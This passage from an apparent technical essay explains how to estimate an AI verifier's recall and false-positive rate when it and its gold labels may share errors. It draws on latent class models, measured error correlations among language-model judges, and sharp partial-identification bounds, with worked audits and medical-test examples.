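Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, credit Vacek with extending Hui and Walter's model to tests that depend on each other. Vacek's 1985 extension adds one number for truly correct responses, c₁, and one for truly incorrect responses, c₀:

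P(V = 1, G = 1 | Y = 1) = r_V r_G + c₁

P(V = 1, G = 1 | Y = 0) = f_V f_G + c₀

These are the Cov(V, G | Y) terms from the earlier formula for shared errors. A positive c₁ makes the sources agree more often on correct responses without changing the recall of either. If both err on 10% of correct responses, c₁ can range from −0.01, when they never err together, to 0.09, when they make exactly the same errors.

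The extra terms also enter the covariance that the audit observes:

cov(V, G) = π(1 − π) J_V J_G + πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀

A large covariance can therefore come from accurate sources or from shared errors. The table gives the updated count of unknowns, assuming that error rates and covariances are the same in every population.

| Design | Free numbers | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, verifier and gold label dependent |
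|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two sources, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Two sources, three populations | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Two sources, four populations | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Three sources, one population | 7 | 7 | 9 |

### Why enough free numbers can still be too few

Two sources do not work with either three or four populations, although by the table's count three populations should be just enough and four should leave two numbers to spare.

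Suppose the verifier and the gold labels each err on 10% of responses, correct or incorrect, and are both wrong on 3%, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Then c₁ and c₀ are both 0.02. Populations with three different base rates would give these shares:

| Base rate | Both accept | Only the verifier accepts | Only the gold label accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23% | 7% | 7% | 63% |
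| 50% | 43% | 7% | 7% | 43% |
| 75% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 23% |

All three rows fit just as well if each source errs on 7% of responses and the two never err together, with base rates of 26.7%, 50% and 73.3%. They also fit if each source errs on 20% and the two err together on 13%, with base rates of 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%. Any error rate from 7% to 30% can fit the rows. Hui and Walter's method, which assumes independence, would give 7.6%.

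Each population is a mixture of the same two profiles, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones. Collecting more populations gives more mixtures, but we can't tell from them how far beyond the mixtures the pure profiles lie. Each new population adds three numbers. Two of them only confirm that it is a mixture of the same profiles, and the third is offset by a new unknown, the population's own base rate. With two dependent sources, the data are therefore always two numbers short of determining the profiles, however many populations a team collects. Independence supplies the two missing equations, one for each profile.

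Statisticians have made the same mistake in more elaborate models. Ouyang and Xu (2021), in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates*, show that a set of identifiability conditions published for such models in 2004 is necessary but not sufficient. They distinguish local identifiability, where no other solution lies close to the true one, from global identifiability, where no other solution exists. Erdfelder and Moshagen (2013), in *Conjoint measurement of disorder prevalence, test sensitivity, and test specificity*, point out that a model with a test and an imperfect reference in several populations generally lacks global identifiability, even with independent errors. The mirror-image solution, with the two classes swapped, is enough to cause this, and assuming a positive Youden's J rules that solution out. The range from 7% to 30% results from a failure of local identifiability,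 which no assumption about signs removes.

Researchers do fit such models, using prior distributions. *Comparison of multi-parallel qPCR and double-slide Kato-Katz*, a study of intestinal worms in Bangladeshi children, compared a DNA test with egg counts under a microscope. Its model includes covariance terms because both tests depend on how many worms a child carries. The model leaves out separate hidden variables for worm count and DNA concentration because it would not be identifiable with them. But even without those variables, two tests are too few to identify a model with covariance terms, by the argument above, so the priors must have determined part of the result.

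### Four explanations of the same counts

A third source doesn't solve the problem if two of the three share errors. Take the same verifier and gold labels at a base rate of 50%, and add a third source that also errs 10% of the time but independently of the other two. In 20,000 responses, the expected counts are:

| Verifier | Gold label | Third source | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | accepts | 7,500 |
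| accepts | accepts | rejects | 1,100 |
| accepts | rejects | accepts | 700 |
| rejects | accepts | accepts | 700 |

The other four patterns mirror these, with the same counts. The observed covariance between the verifier and the gold labels is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.18, and the covariance of either one with the third source is 0.16. Under the independent model, π(1 − π)J² for the verifier is 0.18 × 0.16/0.16 = 0.18, which gives an estimated J of 0.849 and an error rate of 7.6%. For the third source, π(1 − π)J² is 0.16 × 0.16/0.18 = 0.142, which gives an estimated J of 0.754 and an error rate of 12.3%.

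The model fits all eight counts exactly, but so do other explanations. It overestimates the accuracy of the two sources that share errors and underestimates that of the third, which shares none.

| Explanation | Verifier's error rate | Gold labels' error rate | Third source's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 7.6% | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| Verifier and gold label both wrong on 3% (true) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
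| Verifier and gold label both wrong on 11% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Verifier and third source both wrong on 3.2% | 10% | 5% | 14.4% |

Shared errors distort estimates of a low false-positive rate more. The earlier verifier, with 94% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, shares 116 errors with the gold labels and so produces the same four counts as the worked audit. If we add a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate whose errors are independent of both, the independent three-source model estimates the verifier's false-positive rate at 1.0%, half the true value. This happens because the verifier and the gold labels wrongly accept the same 100 responses, and the judge correctly rejects about 95 of them. The model attributes most of those rejections to the judge missing correct responses, so it estimates the judge's miss rate at 10.9% instead of 10%. The only warning is an estimated α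 of −0.07%, which is close enough to zero to be due to chance.

### When every source is wrong for the same reason

With four or more sources, a team can test whether their errors are correlated. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares laboratory methods for reading a genetic variant, recommends adding correlation terms to the model and checking whether the fit improves. It found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its own data, and cites other studies that found either that the independence assumption was reasonable or that the model was robust to violations of it.

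A simple version of the check uses four sources. If their errors are independent, cov(V, G) × cov(C, D) equals cov(V, C) × cov(G, D). Adding a fourth source, D, with independent 10% errors to the example makes the first product 0.0288 and the second 0.0256, so the check detects the errors that the verifier and the gold labels share.

The check fails if every source wrongly accepts the same responses. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 incorrect responses are so fluent that every source accepts them exactly as often as it accepts correct ones. The verifier has 95% recall and accepts 0.1% of the other 9,800 incorrect responses. It therefore accepts about 200 incorrect responses, a false-positive rate of 2.0%. The independent model puts the 200 fluent responses in the same class as the correct ones and estimates the rate at 0.1%. The model fits perfectly however many such sources there are, so the check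 does not detect the error.

The model has estimated how well the verifier separates responses that look right from those that look wrong. In a related point about disease, Asselineau, Perez and colleagues write in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016) that a latent class model defines the true status statistically. That definition can differ from the one a team cares about, and the team can't detect the difference from the labels.

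### Choosing a dependence model

With enough sources, a team can fit a model that allows for shared errors, but it has to choose how to model the sharing. A random-effects model gives every response a hidden difficulty that varies smoothly and affects all the sources. A finite mixture model assumes that some responses are so clear that no source gets them wrong, and that the sources can err on the rest. Albert and Dodd compared these two kinds of model. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, the main findings of this line of work were that the models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with ten tests or fewer it is typically very difficult to tell statistically which kind is right. The paper also describes ten tests as unrealistic in most medical studies. A team can afford ten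 language-model judges, but their errors may be too similar for the extra judges to help much.

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when the analyst chooses the wrong model structure. Each data set had 500 people, half of them infected, who all took five tests. One test resembled a bacterial culture, with 65% sensitivity, 99% specificity and errors independent of the other tests. The other four resembled antibody blood tests, with 65% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In three of the four scenarios, the blood tests shared errors among infected people, uninfected people or both. The simulation produced these shared errors by giving each person a hidden number that raised or lowered the accuracy of all four blood tests together, so that their sensitivity was between 48% and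 78% for the middle half of infected people.

The team generated 1,000 data sets for each scenario and fitted five models to every data set. The table shows how often the models' 95% intervals contained the true value when the blood tests shared errors only among infected people.

| Model | Blood tests' sensitivity | Culture's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is perfect | 89.1% | 0% |
| All errors independent | 80.4% | 8.3% |
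| Dependence among infected people | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Dependence among uninfected people | 79.4% | 8.4% |
| Dependence among both | 95.0% | 96.7% |

The independent model gives its worst result for the culture, the one test that shared no errors with the others, as with the third source above. Some infected people test negative on all four blood tests and positive on culture. The independent model treats the four negative results as strong evidence that a person is healthy, so it counts the positive culture as a false alarm. An audit with four language-model judges and one careful human could go wrong in the same way and make the human look like the unreliable source.

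Keddie and colleagues advise modelling dependence among infected people by default, because doing so lost at most 2% in efficiency when the tests were independent. They recommend allowing dependence among both infected and uninfected people if there is any suggestion of it, but that model was harder to fit. It gave convergence warnings in 3% to 13% of the data sets, which they dropped from the results, and its estimates for the culture were less precise. They also found that the model assuming independence did much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, even when the tests were dependent.

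They stress shared errors among infected people because their tests made most of their errors there. When a verifier's false-positive rate is in question, shared errors on incorrect responses matter more, even if rare. Their estimates also describe the median person, but a verifier audit needs the average. With a median specificity of 90% and the variation they simulated, the average false-positive rate is about 13% rather than 10%.

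They then re-analysed real data on 320 feverish patients in Thailand who had five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Assuming dependence in both classes instead of independence lowered the estimated specificity of one blood test from 87% to 76% and of another from 76% to 65%. The model with dependence in both classes predicted the data best, but only slightly better than the models with dependence in one class. Even so, its specificity estimates differed by 2 to 9 points from those of the model with dependence only among the infected.

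Cerullo and colleagues criticise this simulation. They say that its main conclusion was already known, that an inefficient way of writing the model caused the convergence problems, and that it used only one prior on dependence without justifying it. That prior implies a median correlation of 0.23 between tests, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.82. They also inspected the code of a 2021 simulation and found that it let the hidden number vary from test to test, which removes the dependence the model was meant to represent.

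Their own simulation compares two models. The latent trait model is a random-effects model like the one above, in which a single hidden number per person produces all the correlations. In the latent class multivariate probit model, each person has a hidden score on each test, and the test is positive if the score is above zero. Within each class, the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution in which every pair of tests has its own correlation.

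| Five tests, one population | Unknowns | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 11 | 31 |
| Latent trait | 21 | 31 |
| Multivariate probit | 31 | 31 |

The multivariate probit model did best overall. The latent trait model did acceptably on data simulated from it but failed when the correlations differed a lot between pairs of tests, and it sometimes did worse than assuming independence. Because it uses a single hidden number, it can't represent, for example, two judges from one company and two from another whose errors are correlated within each company but not across companies. Making both pairs strongly correlated forces a correlation across the companies as well. When sensitivities were high, getting the correlations right mattered less.

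With five tests, the multivariate probit model has 31 unknowns and the data provide 31 free numbers, so no degrees of freedom are left over even if the model is identifiable. With four tests, it has 21 unknowns and only 15 free numbers. Cerullo and colleagues acknowledge identifiability problems and rely on priors, including ones that keep every correlation positive. Their results are a good reason to prefer the flexible model when a team has real knowledge to put into those priors. Without such knowledge, the added flexibility mainly gives the priors more influence on the answer.

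### How often language models err together

The claim that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The study gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible. A hundred people had labelled each item, and an error meant disagreeing with their majority. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors on the main dataset was 0.39. The effective number of votes among k judges is

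k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the average of the nine. At a correlation of 0.39, it cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges a team adds. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

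Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same correlation for newer models that chose the better of two responses.

| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| The same nine (Kohli) | RewardBench, choosing the better response | 0.44 | 2.0 of 9 |
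| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |

Using judges from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors much less correlated. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of several hundred models, also reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

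In the three-source example, the correlation between the verifier's errors and the gold labels' errors is 0.02/0.09 = 0.22, about the same as for the small open-weight models. If it were 0.56, a model that assumes independent errors would estimate an error rate of 4.1% for the verifier and the gold labels and 15.1% for the third source, even though all three err 10% of the time. If the third source's errors were just as strongly correlated with those of the other two, the estimate would be 4.1% for all three.

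Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's algorithm on the panel. It labelled 70.7% of the items in the main dataset correctly, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On the other three datasets, it did slightly better than the majority on one, slightly worse on another and the same on the third. Weighting judges by their accuracy on gold labels, which the algorithm did not have, also helped little. A weighting based on the correlations helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

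Two further studies measure errors on tasks less similar to verification. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. An answer key built by majority vote is likely to have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors in forecasting 568 events, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An event that surprises everybody counts as an error for all three models, so some of this correlation would remain even if they reasoned quite differently.

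All of these correlations are computed against gold labels, and errors in those labels inflate them. When a gold label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item. Suppose frontier judges have a true error rate of 5%, their errors are independent, and 4% of the gold labels are wrong. The judges would then have a measured accuracy of 91.4% and an error correlation of 0.40 with each other. Their error correlation with a weak judge measured at 66% accuracy would be only 0.09. Hossain and colleagues report similar figures for RewardBench, where frontier judges had accuracies around 90%, correlations of 0.40 to 0.42 with each other, and a correlation of 0.07 with open-weight judges.

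That doesn't prove that RewardBench has 4% wrong labels, since items that are hard specifically for strong models would produce the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels raised the correlation from 0.21 to at most 0.23. But they did this for the open-weight judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels hardly matter. Kohli's items have a related problem, since people disagree about many of them and the majority label may be only the more popular reading. Kohli found a strong correlation (2.7 effective votes) even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. I therefore expect language-model judges to share many of their errors, but I trust the exact size of the published correlations less.

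### What makes the error rates recoverable

The surest remedy is to have an adjudicator re-label some of the responses. *Latent Class Analysis* calls this including a partial gold standard, and Hossain and colleagues also advise using a small trusted set to find the judges' shared mistakes. The four explanations of the three-source counts predict different results from an adjudicator.

| Explanation | Share correct where only the third source rejects | Share correct where only the gold label rejects |
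|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 95.4% | 87.7% |
| Verifier and gold label both wrong on 3% (true) | 75.5% | 90.0% |
| Verifier and gold label both wrong on 11% | 0% | 100% |
| Verifier and third source both wrong on 3.2% | 96.9% | 56.3% |

A hundred re-checks in each group would be enough to distinguish these explanations, since the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. In the likelihood, a re-checked response contributes only the term for its true class, instead of the sum of the terms for both classes. The sample must also include responses that every source accepted, because the fluent wrong answers are almost certainly among them. If the adjudicator re-checks enough responses with each pattern of labels, the stratified estimator gives the rates without any dependence model, and the latent class model only adds precision.

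The other remedy is a source whose errors are known to be independent of the verifier's. The team also needs to know that source's error rates or have two populations with different base rates, since the first three explanations in the table all have an independent third source and independence alone doesn't rule any of them out. If the team knows the error rates, it can use the source in place of the gold labels and apply the ordinary correction. If it has two populations, it can apply Hui and Walter's method to the verifier and the source, without the gold labels. With two such sources that are also independent of each other, one population is enough.

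Using a weak model as the independent source helps, but less than its low correlation with stronger models suggests. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. But the method relies on the covariance between the two sources, which is small when one of them is weak, so even a low correlation can inflate it noticeably. With judges that err on 8% and 34% of items, a correlation of 0.07 inflates the covariance by about 13%, compared with about 23% for two frontier judges with a correlation of 0.56. A human annotator or a formal proof checker is more likely to be independent, provided that neither relies on the verifier's answer key.

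If neither option is available, a team has to restrict the model with something it knows. It can assume a value for the covariance and solve for the rest. In the three-source example, a covariance of 0.01 gives an error rate of 8.8% for the verifier and 11.2% for the third source, while 0.03 gives 11.3% and 8.7%. A restriction is easier to defend when it follows from how a source works. For example, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer can't share false acceptances with another source, so c₀ is zero. Even then, with two sources and two populations, the model has six unknowns and the data supply six free numbers, but the solution isn't unique because the profile for correct responses can still vary along the line of mixtures. A team that can defend only a range for the covariance can compute bounds on the error rates.

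## Bounds on the verifier's error rates without assuming independent errors

A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range of values. A verifier's recall and false-positive rate are partially identified when the verifier and its gold labels may share errors. A team can either add an assumption, such as independence, that picks out one value, or report every value that fits both the data and the assumptions it is willing to defend. Obradović applies the second approach, which comes from econometrics, to a medical test judged against an imperfect reference whose error rates are known. Thibodeau (1981), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests*, and Emerson, Waikar and colleagues (2018), in *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference*, derived earlier bounds for the same problem.

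### The smallest and largest overlap

If a team knows α and β, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the base rate whether or not the errors are independent, because the formula doesn't involve the verifier. In the 20,000-response audit, the gold labels wrongly reject 300 of the 10,000 correct responses and wrongly accept 100 of the 10,000 incorrect ones. The only unknown is how many of those 400 the verifier also gets wrong.

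If the verifier judges all 400 mislabelled responses correctly, it accepts the 300 correct responses that were labelled incorrect. Of the 384 accepted responses labelled incorrect, 300 are then correct and 84 are real false positives. The verifier also rejects the 100 incorrect responses that were labelled correct. If it instead misjudges all 400, all 384 are real false positives, and so are another 100 of the 9,216 accepted responses labelled correct.

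| Cell | Responses | Truly incorrect, no shared errors | Truly incorrect, 400 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, gold "correct" | 9,216 | 0 | 100 |
| Accepted, gold "incorrect" | 384 | 84 | 384 |
| Rejected, gold "correct" | 584 | 100 | 0 |
| Rejected, gold "incorrect" | 9,816 | 9,816 | 9,516 |
| False-positive rate | | 0.84% | 4.84% |
| Recall | | 95.2% | 91.2% |

Each shared error adds one false positive. Writing N₁ and N₀ for the numbers of truly correct and truly incorrect responses, and s for the number of shared errors,

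f = (b − βN₁ + s) / N₀

If the errors are independent, the number of shared errors s is 16 and f is 1.00%. If s is 116, f is 2.00%, which is the rate for the other verifier that fits the same four counts.

To get the bounds for any audit, we need the limits on s. Let s₁ be the number of correct responses that the verifier and the labels both reject, and s₀ the number of incorrect responses that both accept, so that s = s₁ + s₀. Then

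max(0, βN₁ − b) ≤ s₁ ≤ min(βN₁, d)

max(0, αN₀ − c) ≤ s₀ ≤ min(αN₀, a)

The upper limits hold because shared errors can't outnumber the labels' errors or the responses in the cell where they fall. The lower limits apply when the labels contain more errors of one kind than there are disagreements where those errors could fall. If 300 correct responses are labeled incorrect, but the verifier accepted only 200 of all the responses labeled incorrect, it must have rejected at least 100 of the 300.

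Obradović proves that s₁ and s₀ can take any pair of values within these limits, so every false-positive rate between the two ends fits the data. Such bounds are called sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires a further assumption. Emerson and colleagues had given the same limits for sensitivity and specificity separately, without discussing whether they were sharp.

Unless a or d is very small, the range for f has a width of

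[min(αN₀, c) + min(βN₁, b)] / N₀

In the worked audit that is 400/10,000, or four percentage points. The width depends strongly on the base rate. The next table uses the same verifier, labels and audit size as the worked example, with independent errors.

| Base rate | Bounds on f (true 1%) | Bounds on recall (true 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97% to 2.31% | 83.2% to 95.2% |
| 50% | 0.84% to 4.84% | 91.2% to 95.2% |
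| 90% | 0% to 27.6% | 92.0% to 95.1% |

A team that cares about the false-positive rate should therefore audit on responses that are mostly wrong, as it should when it assumes independence.

The disagreement counts b and c also limit the width of the bounds, so they are tight for a verifier that rarely disagrees with the labels, even if the labels are poor. The verifier in the earlier example repeated all 400 label errors and had a measured false-positive rate of zero, which the correction that assumes independence would change to −3%. Its b is 0 and its c is 200, so it must have repeated all 300 false rejections. The bounds are 0% to 1% for f, whose true value is 1%, and 95% to 96% for recall, whose true value is 95%.

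### Why the two rates lie on a line

The verifier accepted 9,600 responses in the worked audit. If more of these are incorrect, fewer are correct, so a higher false-positive rate always comes with a lower recall. Here the two must add up to 96%, and in general

πr + (1 − π)f = share of responses the verifier accepts

The possible pairs of false-positive rate and recall form a line segment from (0.84%, 95.2%) to (4.84%, 91.2%). Obradović states the result for sensitivity and specificity, which rise together along the segment, so recall is highest where the false-positive rate is lowest.

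Most pairs of values from the two ranges are impossible, so reporting the ranges separately is misleading. If recall and the false-positive rate were both at the top of their ranges, at 95.2% and 4.84%, the verifier would have accepted 10,000 responses, more than it did. The measured recall of 94.0% and false-positive rate of 3.8% each fall within their own range, but they add up to 97.8%, so they can't both be the true rates if α and β are right.

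The segment gives a narrower range than the whole rectangle when a team uses the verifier to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a new batch of responses and its error rates haven't changed. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the verifier gives an accuracy of 62.7% at one end of the segment and 63.9% at the other. The whole rectangle would give a range of 61.1% to 65.5%, nearly four times as wide. If the verifier had accepted 48% of the new batch, the same share as in the audit, every point on the segment would give an accuracy of exactly 50%. Obradović notes that the older bounds of Thibodeau and of Emerson and colleagues don't give this narrower range, because they treat the two rates separately.

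### Assuming that the verifier repeats the labels' errors

A team that knows something about how errors arise can shorten the segment. Obradović's main example is a tendency to wrongly agree, his name for an assumption that the medical literature had used loosely. Under this assumption, when the reference errs on a patient, the new test is at least as likely to make the same error as to get the patient right. In the notation above, s₁ is at least βN₁/2 for correct responses, and s₀ is at least αN₀/2 for incorrect ones. A team can assume either inequality or both.

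| Assumption | Shared errors | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 400 | 0.84% to 4.84% | 91.2% to 95.2% |
| Sharing at least as common as chance, in both classes | 16 to 400 | 1.00% to 4.84% | 91.2% to 95.0% |
| Tendency to wrongly agree on incorrect responses | 50 to 400 | 1.34% to 4.84% | 91.2% to 94.7% |
| Tendency to wrongly agree on correct responses | 150 to 400 | 2.34% to 4.84% | 91.2% to 93.7% |
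| Tendency to wrongly agree on both | 200 to 400 | 2.84% to 4.84% | 91.2% to 93.2% |
| Tendency to get the labels' errors right, on both | 0 to 200 | 0.84% to 2.84% | 93.2% to 95.2% |

With the assumption for both classes, the range for f is half as wide, 2.84% to 4.84%, and no longer contains the true 1%. The assumption is false here because we built the audit with independent errors, so the verifier repeats only 16 of the labels' 400 errors, far fewer than half. We can't tell from the four counts that the assumption is wrong.

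The assumption in the second row is much weaker. If shared errors are at least as common as chance would produce, the correction that assumes independence gives the lowest possible false-positive rate and the highest possible recall. Thibodeau's framework assumed that errors are positively correlated and that the reference is at least as accurate as the new test. Obradović's bounds need neither assumption.

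The stronger assumption is most credible when the verifier and the labels share an answer key that causes most of the label errors. It is least credible for a rule-based checker audited by careful people, where the opposite assumption, in the last row, is much more reasonable.

Language-model judges checked against labels from other language models fall in between. If two judges each err on 10% of responses, an error correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's main dataset, means that one judge repeats 45% of the other's errors. At 0.56, the correlation for three recent frontier models, it repeats 60%. Since errors in the benchmark labels probably inflate those correlations, "at least half" seems too strong as a default for judges.

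The assumption also implies a minimum error rate for the verifier. A verifier that repeats at least half of the labels' false acceptances has a false-positive rate of at least α/2, and one that repeats at least half of their false rejections has a miss rate of at least β/2. If α is 1% and other evidence puts a symbolic checker's false-positive rate near 0.1%, the assumption can't hold for incorrect responses.

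It may also hold for one class only. Obradović reports Valenstein's suggestion that rapid strep tests and throat cultures share both kinds of error, but for different reasons. A badly taken swab makes both tests miss an infection, and both give a false positive for a patient with a viral sore throat who also carries the bacteria. For code, the verifier and the gold labels will accept the same wrong programs if their tests miss the same rare case. But a hidden test that requires a function name the task doesn't state rejects correct programs that the verifier's own tests accept. In that situation, a team should make the assumption for incorrect responses only. This would be right for the verifier with 116 shared errors, which repeats all 100 of the labels' false acceptances but only 16 of their 300 false rejections. Its true rate of 2% lies within the resulting range of 1.34% to 4.84%, but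 outside the range that assumes the tendency for both classes.

### When α and β are only roughly known

So far α and β have been exact. Obradović also allows them to lie anywhere in a stated set, for example all values of β between 2% and 4%. The method computes the segment for each pair of values in the set and keeps every point on at least one segment. The result is usually a region rather than a single segment.

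| α | β | Bounds on f | Bounds on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.84% to 4.80% | 92.1% to 95.1% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.84% to 4.84% | 91.2% to 95.2% |
| 1% | 4% | 0% to 4.88% | 90.2% to 95.0% |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | 2% to 4% | 0% to 5.4% | 90.2% to 95.7% |

The lower end of the range for f depends heavily on β, but the upper end, b/N₀ + α, barely changes with it. A team that only wants the false-positive rate can ignore α if the errors are independent. Otherwise, α matters as much as any other quantity for the worst case, because the verifier may also accept items that the labels wrongly accept, and comparing it with the labels would not reveal those false positives.

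Applied work often varies α and β but still assumes independent errors. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head CT*, a validation study of stroke-detection software, recalculated the software's sensitivity and specificity at nine combinations of assumed sensitivity and specificity for the radiologists. It called the result an envelope, but each point in it assumes independence. In the worked audit, with β between 2% and 4%, this method would give a false-positive rate between 0% and 2%, while the bounds without that assumption reach 4.9%, so a reader could easily mistake the method's range for a worst case.

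Dropping independence also changes which values of β are possible. Independence ruled out a β of 5% because it gave a false-positive rate of −1%, but the bounds without independence allow it, with a false-positive rate between 0% and 4.9% and at least 127 shared errors. Emerson and colleagues showed that a given set of counts is compatible with conditional independence only over a restricted range of prevalence. In the worked audit, independent errors could have produced the four counts only if between 46% and 51% of the responses are correct.

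An audit needs a way to choose the set of allowed values for α and β. Obradović acknowledges that measuring a reference's accuracy seems to require a better reference, whose accuracy must be measured in turn, but argues that the usual practice makes a stronger assumption by treating the reference as perfect. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which studies panels of language-model raters, uses validated lower confidence limits on sensitivity and specificity. An audit could estimate such limits from a re-labelled sample of similar responses.

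### Bounds are not confidence intervals

The bounds, 0.84% to 4.84%, are wide because the overlap is unknown, not because of sampling variation, so they would be just as wide with two million responses.

Chance affects the counts used to calculate the ends of the interval, so an audit has sampling uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the overlap. In the worked audit of 20,000 responses, a 95% confidence set for f that allows for both would run from about 0.5% to 5.2%. With 1,000 responses it would run from 0% to about 6%, and with two million from 0.81% to 4.87%. Collecting more than 20,000 responses would therefore narrow the set very little, and money is better spent on learning about the overlap.

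Obradović builds such sets by testing a fine grid of possible sensitivity and specificity pairs. Each limit on the overlap becomes an inequality between averages in the data, and the set contains the pairs for which the data do not contradict these inequalities. In large samples, the set covers every point on the true segment with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee requires that none of the four cells has a probability close to zero. Obradović considers that reasonable for the COVID-19 data, though one sample has only two people in its smallest cell. The same problem arises with a good verifier that rarely accepts a gold-incorrect response.

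### The COVID-19 antigen test

The BinaxNOW antigen test shows how tight the bounds can be. In the final results of the study behind its US authorisation, 460 people with recent symptoms took both the antigen test and a PCR test. Both tests were positive for 99 people, only PCR for 18, only the antigen test for 5, and neither for 338. Measured against PCR, the antigen test missed 18 of 117 infections, or 15.4%.

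If PCR gives no false positives and detects 90% of infections, as Obradović assumes, the 117 positives imply 130 infections, 13 of which PCR missed. Those 13 are among the 343 people with a negative PCR result, only 5 of whom tested positive on the antigen test. The antigen test therefore detected between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections, so its true false-negative rate is between 20% and 23.9%, the range mentioned earlier. If the two tests' errors were independent, the antigen test would have detected about 11 of the 13 infections PCR missed, more than twice the 5 positives available. Independence is therefore hard to believe under the same assumption about PCR.

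Obradović repeated the analysis on data from a separate study at a community testing site. He assumed that the two tests tend to wrongly agree on infected people, since both typically use swabs from the same place.

| Sample | People | Apparent false-negative rate | Bounds, no assumption about overlap | Bounds with tendency to wrongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation study, symptoms | 460 | 15.4% | 20.0% to 23.9% | 20.0% to 23.9% |
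| Community site, symptoms | 929 | 18.1% | 25.6% to 26.3% | 25.6% to 26.3% |
| Community site, no symptoms | 877 | 31.2% | 28.8% to 38.1% | 33.1% to 38.1% |

For people with symptoms, the assumption makes no difference, because so few people with a negative PCR result had a positive antigen test that the overlap must be large. For people without symptoms it matters, because without it the apparent rate lies inside the bounds and might be correct. The finding that the apparent rate is too low therefore holds without the assumption in the first two samples but depends on it in the third.

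All three depend on PCR's assumed sensitivity, which is open to doubt. One of the two sources for it re-tested stored negative samples with other PCR assays. If a swab from an infected person picked up no virus, the re-tests would also be negative and the infection would not be counted, so the sensitivity could be below 90%. Obradović reports that most of the available data sets point to a lower value, and widens the assumption to a range of 80% to 90%. This raises the upper bound for the first sample to 32.3% and leaves the lower bound at 20%. Assuming a sensitivity above 90% reduces the lower bound, but it stays above the apparent rate unless PCR is perfect.

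US regulators had authorised tests with an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%. In the first sample the test just reaches that figure in the best case, and in the other two it falls short throughout. (Obradović also compares the 38.1% with the 8.3% that the study's interim results gave, a ratio of 4.59, but the interim figure came from people with symptoms, so the ratio partly reflects the difference between the two groups.)

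### Are wide bounds any use?

Emerson and colleagues found that such bounds are sometimes tight enough to be informative and sometimes quite wide. In the worked audit, the bounds are 0.84% and 4.84%, so an engineer could fairly object that they don't show whether the verifier meets a target of 1% or has an error rate almost five times that high. The bounds also give no reason to prefer any value between them, and weighting the values by plausibility would require a prior distribution.

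Obradović replies that wide sharp bounds can be narrowed only with another assumption or a better reference. The single figure of 1.00% depends on an assumption about shared errors that the audit can't test, and reporting it alone hides this dependence. People who disagree about how often the verifier repeats the labels' errors can still agree on the bounds, since each of their estimates lies within them.

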